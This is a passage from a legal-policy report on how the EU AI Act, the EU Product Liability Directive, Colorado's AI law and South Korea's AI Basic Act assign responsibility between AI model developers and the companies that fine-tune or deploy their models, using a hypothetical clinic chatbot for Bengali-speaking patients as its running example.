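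This moves the duties to a company that may be unable to carry them out. The Canadian company would have to summarise training data it has never seen. It could ask the developer for help, but a developer that has refused to enter the EU market has little reason to help. The rule does give the Canadian company a strong incentive to choose another model.

Meta's EU restriction on its multimodal Llama 4 models doesn't cover finished products, so an American company can build one of the models into an app and sell it in Germany. The Commission requires a developer to rule out this kind of integration too before the provider's duties move to anyone else, so Meta's clause probably doesn't move them.

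### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards for them weren't ready. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable.

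| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines for breaking those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duty to use representative data is therefore among the last to take effect. The Commission can already fine model providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the duties it can enforce have little to do with whether a model suits the people who use it.

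The Commission's AI Office has begun enforcing the Act. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on models. These companies have a right under the Act to complain about a model's provider.

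This is the kind of forum that Cooper and colleagues want, where someone can hold a distant developer accountable. A Portuguese software company could complain that a developer had failed to give it documentation it was owed. It would have a much weaker case if it complained that the model refused too many harmless questions in Portuguese, because no duty clearly covers that.

### Compensation for a defective model

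The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person need not prove fault, but they must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage. According to Product Law Perspective, a legal blog, the makers of defective components can also be liable.

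Suppose the clinic were in Rome and served Bangladeshi patients, and an Italian start-up had built the clinic's chatbot on the Californian model. A patient who fell ill after following its advice could sue the start-up as the chatbot's manufacturer, and might also have a claim against the Californian developer for a defective component. Under Article 7, a court deciding whether the chatbot was defective would consider its foreseeable uses and the particular needs of the people it was intended for. Questions in Bengali are easy to foresee at a clinic with many Bengali-speaking patients.

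The directive also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it as a manufacturer, with no threshold for computing power. Where product-safety rules don't define a substantial change, Article 4 counts a change as substantial if it altered the product's performance, purpose or type in a way its maker hadn't foreseen and also increased the danger. Fine-tuning that weakened a model's caution about medicines could qualify. The Commission states that its one-third rule doesn't apply to liability, so someone whose modification used far too little computing power to make them a provider under the AI Act can still have to pay for an injury.

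The start-up could defend itself by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product that its changes hadn't affected. It would need Bengali test results from before and after the fine-tuning. The directive therefore gives adapters a practical reason to run tests that the AI Act doesn't require of them. The Californian developer could argue that the model was probably safe when released, and would also want test results.

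If the patient's claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include a developer's safety tests by language. Where technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it if the patient has shown that it is likely. This addresses part of the problem of many hands, because the patient can be compensated without anyone tracing the answer to one step in the model's training.

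Companies can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, but they can agree among themselves who bears the cost. If the model were Llama, Meta could try to recover from the start-up what it had paid, because the licence requires adapters to cover claims about their use of Llama. A small adapter could therefore have to pay for a weakness that Meta was better placed to find.

### Whether open weights are exempt

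The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Models from large companies probably don't qualify for the exclusion.

Open weights may not count as open-source software under the directive. Its preamble describes such software as having openly shared source code, but most developers of open-weight models keep their training code and data private. A court might accept the weights as equivalent to source code because people can modify them directly, but nobody can be sure yet.

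The other reason is that a free release can still be commercial, because a company can give something away as part of its business. Alibaba sells cloud services on which customers run Qwen, and Meta builds products on its own models, so a court could easily find that their free releases are commercial. Apertus has a better case for being non-commercial, since its developers are public institutions that also publish their data and code. AI Singapore falls in between, because it is publicly funded but develops SEA-LION with commercial partners.

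The patient in Rome would still have a claim despite the exemption. If a company builds an exempt model into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in the model, and the model's developer is not. The law here follows the downstream view of responsibility. It protects researchers who publish models for free and places the risk on companies that sell products based on them.

### Whether poor fit counts as damage

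The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. Its preamble states that discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't by themselves create liability under it.

Most of the mismatches that researchers have measured therefore fall outside the directive, because they injure nobody. Examples are a Japanese model that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan, a model that gives Thai speakers less useful answers, and a model that misrepresents what old people in China think about God. A refusal could lead to a claim only if it caused someone physical harm, and that person would have to show that a safe product would have answered.

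Other laws may still help. A bank whose chatbot served one ethnic group badly could break anti-discrimination law, and a company that advertised a model as politically neutral could be liable for misleading its customers. Those laws mostly apply to the business that deals with the public and rarely reach an original developer abroad, which may not know that the business uses its model.

Making political fit a legal duty would be hard. A court would have to decide, for example, which answer about Taiwan a Japanese user was entitled to, and people who worry about state control of models would not want a government to decide that. China's government does decide such questions, through its content rules. A duty to disclose what a model refuses to answer, and in which languages, would avoid this problem.

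### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's 2024 AI law goes further than the directive on language. It requires developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that help make important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or healthcare. Its definition of discrimination includes unfavourable treatment of people with limited English. A system that worked much worse for a loan applicant writing in Spanish could therefore be unlawful even if nobody was injured.

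Colorado's 2024 AI law defines a "developer" as anyone who builds an AI system or deliberately and substantially modifies one. A modification is substantial if it creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. This test suits fine-tuning better than the EU's one-third rule because it depends on how the change affects people rather than how much computing it took. It is also harder to apply, since anyone who adapts a model has to test for the risk before knowing whether they count as a developer. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 and kept debating its duties, so the 2024 text is better evidence of how a state might divide those duties than of what companies must do now.

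South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, distinguishes companies that develop AI from companies that use it in their own products and services. When the AI is for a "high-impact" purpose such as healthcare, hiring or lending, both must manage risks and provide human oversight, among other duties. A company that uses somebody else's AI can rely on the measures the developer has taken, unless it makes major changes to how the system functions.

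That is a sensible way to avoid making two companies do the same work, but it depends on what counts as a major change. A Korean hospital supplier that fine-tuned a model to write more natural Korean might not think it had changed the model's function. If the fine-tuning also made the model less cautious about medicines, the supplier would be relying on safety tests done before the fine-tuning, even though patients were using the fine-tuned model.
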